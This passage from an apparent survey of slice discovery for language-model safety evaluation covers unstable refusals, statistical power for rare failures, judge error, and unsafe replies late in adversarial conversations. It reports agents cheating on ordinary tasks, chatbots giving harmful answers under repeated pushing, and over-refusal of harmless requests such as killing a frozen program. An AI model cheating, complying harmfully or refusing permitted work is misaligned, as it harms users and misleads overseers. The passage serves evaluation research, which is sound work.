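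Embedding the reasoning might separate them. But developers don't always publish a model's reasoning, and the written text may not reflect what determined the answer. Mao and colleagues tested a repair that rewrites the faulty part of the reasoning and trains the model on the result. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the rate of unsafe answers on a test of deceptive prompts fell from 35.2% to 3.2%. An existing training method lowered it to 7.3%, so a large part of the improvement may not depend on the diagnosis.

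### One output for each input

An ordinary image classifier gives the same photo the same label every time. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small language models. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label. Some of this variation came from the judge rather than the model, but Larsen's examples include a request that produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones.

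The instability was concentrated in certain topics. By Larsen's measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A slice discovery method given only one reply per prompt would therefore have the least reliable data on the borderline topics, where a developer may most need to know what the model does.

Larsen recommends collecting several replies, with more at higher temperatures, and taking the most common label. That makes sense for measuring a model's typical behavior but can hide rare failures. If a prompt gets 18 refusals and 2 harmful answers, its most common label is "refusal". For slice discovery, keeping the prompt's 10% failure rate would be better. Methods that work with a numerical loss, such as SliceLine, could use this rate in place of a yes-or-no error.

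Repeated replies are a poor substitute for more prompts. If $n$ prompts get $m$ replies each, the replies carry about as much information about the group's failure rate as this many independent ones:

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is 1 if each prompt always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if the replies to a prompt are no more alike than replies to different prompts. With 100 prompts, 10 replies each and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 122 independent ones. A researcher who can collect 1,000 replies would learn more about the group from one reply to each of 1,000 different prompts.

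Researchers also have to state whether they are counting failures per reply or prompts that fail at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a method that samples 392 replies to each prompt and succeeds if the best-scoring one is judged harmful. A prompt with a 1% chance of failure per reply has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 replies, and a prompt with a 5% chance is almost certain to. Two groups of prompts with these failure rates would look nearly the same by this measure, even though one fails five times as often per reply.

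Conversations complicate matters further, because a model may fail only after several messages. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), where users kept pushing for harmful answers, nearly all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation. Delayed failures also happen outside tests. *EUDAIMONIA* includes real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the rules and a later one broke a rule.

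*TAF-MED* (2026) followed 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first reply to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,565 turned unsafe at the second. Another 224 turned unsafe at the third, about 17% of the 1,350 that were still safe. After a safe first reply, follow-ups that compared the user with other people led to unsafe guidance 79.9% of the time, versus 21.5% for follow-ups about pharmacies or obtaining a drug.

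Clustering the opening prompts would miss this pattern because the important difference lies in a later message. Embedding the whole conversation might also obscure it, since one message is a small part of a long text. Researchers could instead treat each reply as a separate example, with the latest message and a summary of the earlier ones as its input. They could then group the first unsafe replies from each conversation and compare them with safe replies at the same point in other conversations. Comparing replies from different points might show only that later replies are less safe.

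### Enough errors to form groups

Slice discovery needs many errors, and a safer model makes fewer. Hua and colleagues ran into this when their method had too few errors to learn from on a more accurate toxicity classifier. Failure rates vary widely among recent AI agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those rates, 500 runs would produce 4 failures from Astra and 314 from Flash. Slice discovery might work well on Flash, while a person could read all of Astra's failures.

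Larger tests don't necessarily solve the problem. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 10,000 prompts give 50 failures, or five for each of ten equally common categories. Five is too few to estimate a category's size, because it is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7. A category that averages one failure per 10,000 prompts would have a 37% chance of not appearing in the test.

Showing that one group fails more often than another takes even more data. For true failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of prompts needed in each group is about

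$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 90 |
| 5% and 1% | 280 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

The first row resembles a typical image experiment, where error slices have large gaps. Splitting 10,000 prompts evenly among ten groups gives each group 1,000, less than half the number needed to tell 2% from 1%. Testing all ten groups and correcting for the number of tests would require about 3,900 prompts per group.

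The fixed percentage-point thresholds in the image studies are also unsuitable for rare failures. A model that fails on 0.5% of all prompts and 5% of those in one group fails there at ten times its overall rate, but the group would not meet Domino's 10-point margin or the user study's 20-point threshold. A ratio would be a better standard, as long as the group is large enough for the ratio to be reliable.

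The judge's errors also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 10,000 replies include 50 real failures, and a judge catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of safe replies. It would flag 45 real failures and about 100 safe replies, so more than two-thirds of the data for slice discovery would be safe replies flagged by mistake. A person could read all 145 in a day or two and remove the mistakes. The five missed failures would be much harder to find, because they would be among more than 9,800 replies that the judge didn't flag.

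Researchers can collect more failures by concentrating on prompts that seem risky, as ProbeLLM does when it searches for wrong answers. The measured failure rate will then be too high, but they can correct it if they know how they chose the prompts. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 prompts look risky. Researchers test all of these and a random 1,000 of the other 99,000, and find 50 failures in the first set and 4 in the second. Each failure in the second set represents 99 failures among the 99,000, so the estimate for the full collection is 50 + 4 × 99 = 446 failures, or about 0.45%. Testing these 2,000 prompts produces 54 failures to study, compared with about 9 from 2,000 prompts chosen at random from the full collection.

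The estimate is still uncertain because most of it comes from four failures. It also shows that most failures may lie among prompts nobody considered risky, and a search limited to risky prompts would miss those failures.

### What is easier with text

Text has advantages that could offset some of these problems. A language model can check directly whether a prompt fits a description, as in SemSlicer, so descriptions need no cross-modal embedding. A description can also combine several features, such as "requests in Zulu framed as fiction", and doesn't have to come from a list of phrases.

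New test cases are also easy to produce. Someone who suspects that a classifier fails on blond men in dim light has to find or generate suitable photos. For text, a language model can write 300 prompts that fit a description in minutes, and that is roughly enough to tell a 5% failure rate from a 1% one. New prompts also guard against slices that looked bad by chance, because they played no part in choosing the slice. But a language model may write prompts that are all alike, or milder than those of real users. With MultiMon, GPT-4 succeeded with some descriptions on which GPT-3.5 always failed, which suggests using more than one model to write the prompts.

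Researchers can also change one feature of a prompt and leave the rest alone, which is difficult with photos. This is especially useful for studying over-refusal. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Replacing "kill" with "stop" keeps the meaning of the request the same. If the chatbot refuses 40 out of 100 harmless requests that contain "kill", but only 2 of them after the replacement, the word is causing most of the refusals.

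Researchers could find candidates for such tests by adapting MultiMon's idea of erroneous agreement, in which a system treats two inputs alike although they mean different things. In this case, the two inputs would be a harmless prompt and a harmful one, and the agreement would be that the chatbot refuses both. The search could proceed as follows:

1. Collect harmless prompts that the chatbot refuses.
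2. Pair each one with the most similar harmful prompt that it also refuses.
3. Ask a language model what the pairs have in common, such as a violent word with an innocent meaning.
4. Write new harmless prompts that fit the description, along with versions that lack the suspected feature, and compare the refusal rates.

This search would be less automatic than MultiMon because someone would have to confirm that one prompt in each pair is harmless. A refusal is one of only a few possible outcomes, so a chatbot may refuse two prompts for different reasons. Pairing prompts by the chatbot's internal activations might not work, because *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that wrongly refused prompts did not lie near harmful ones.

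The judge's task is simpler because it only has to recognize a refusal, not decide whether an answer could cause harm. Even so, the two judges in Larsen's study disagreed on about 11% of the replies they both labeled. A reply that gives general safety advice but leaves out what the user asked for could count as either a refusal or an answer, so researchers would need to decide how to label such replies before counting refusals.
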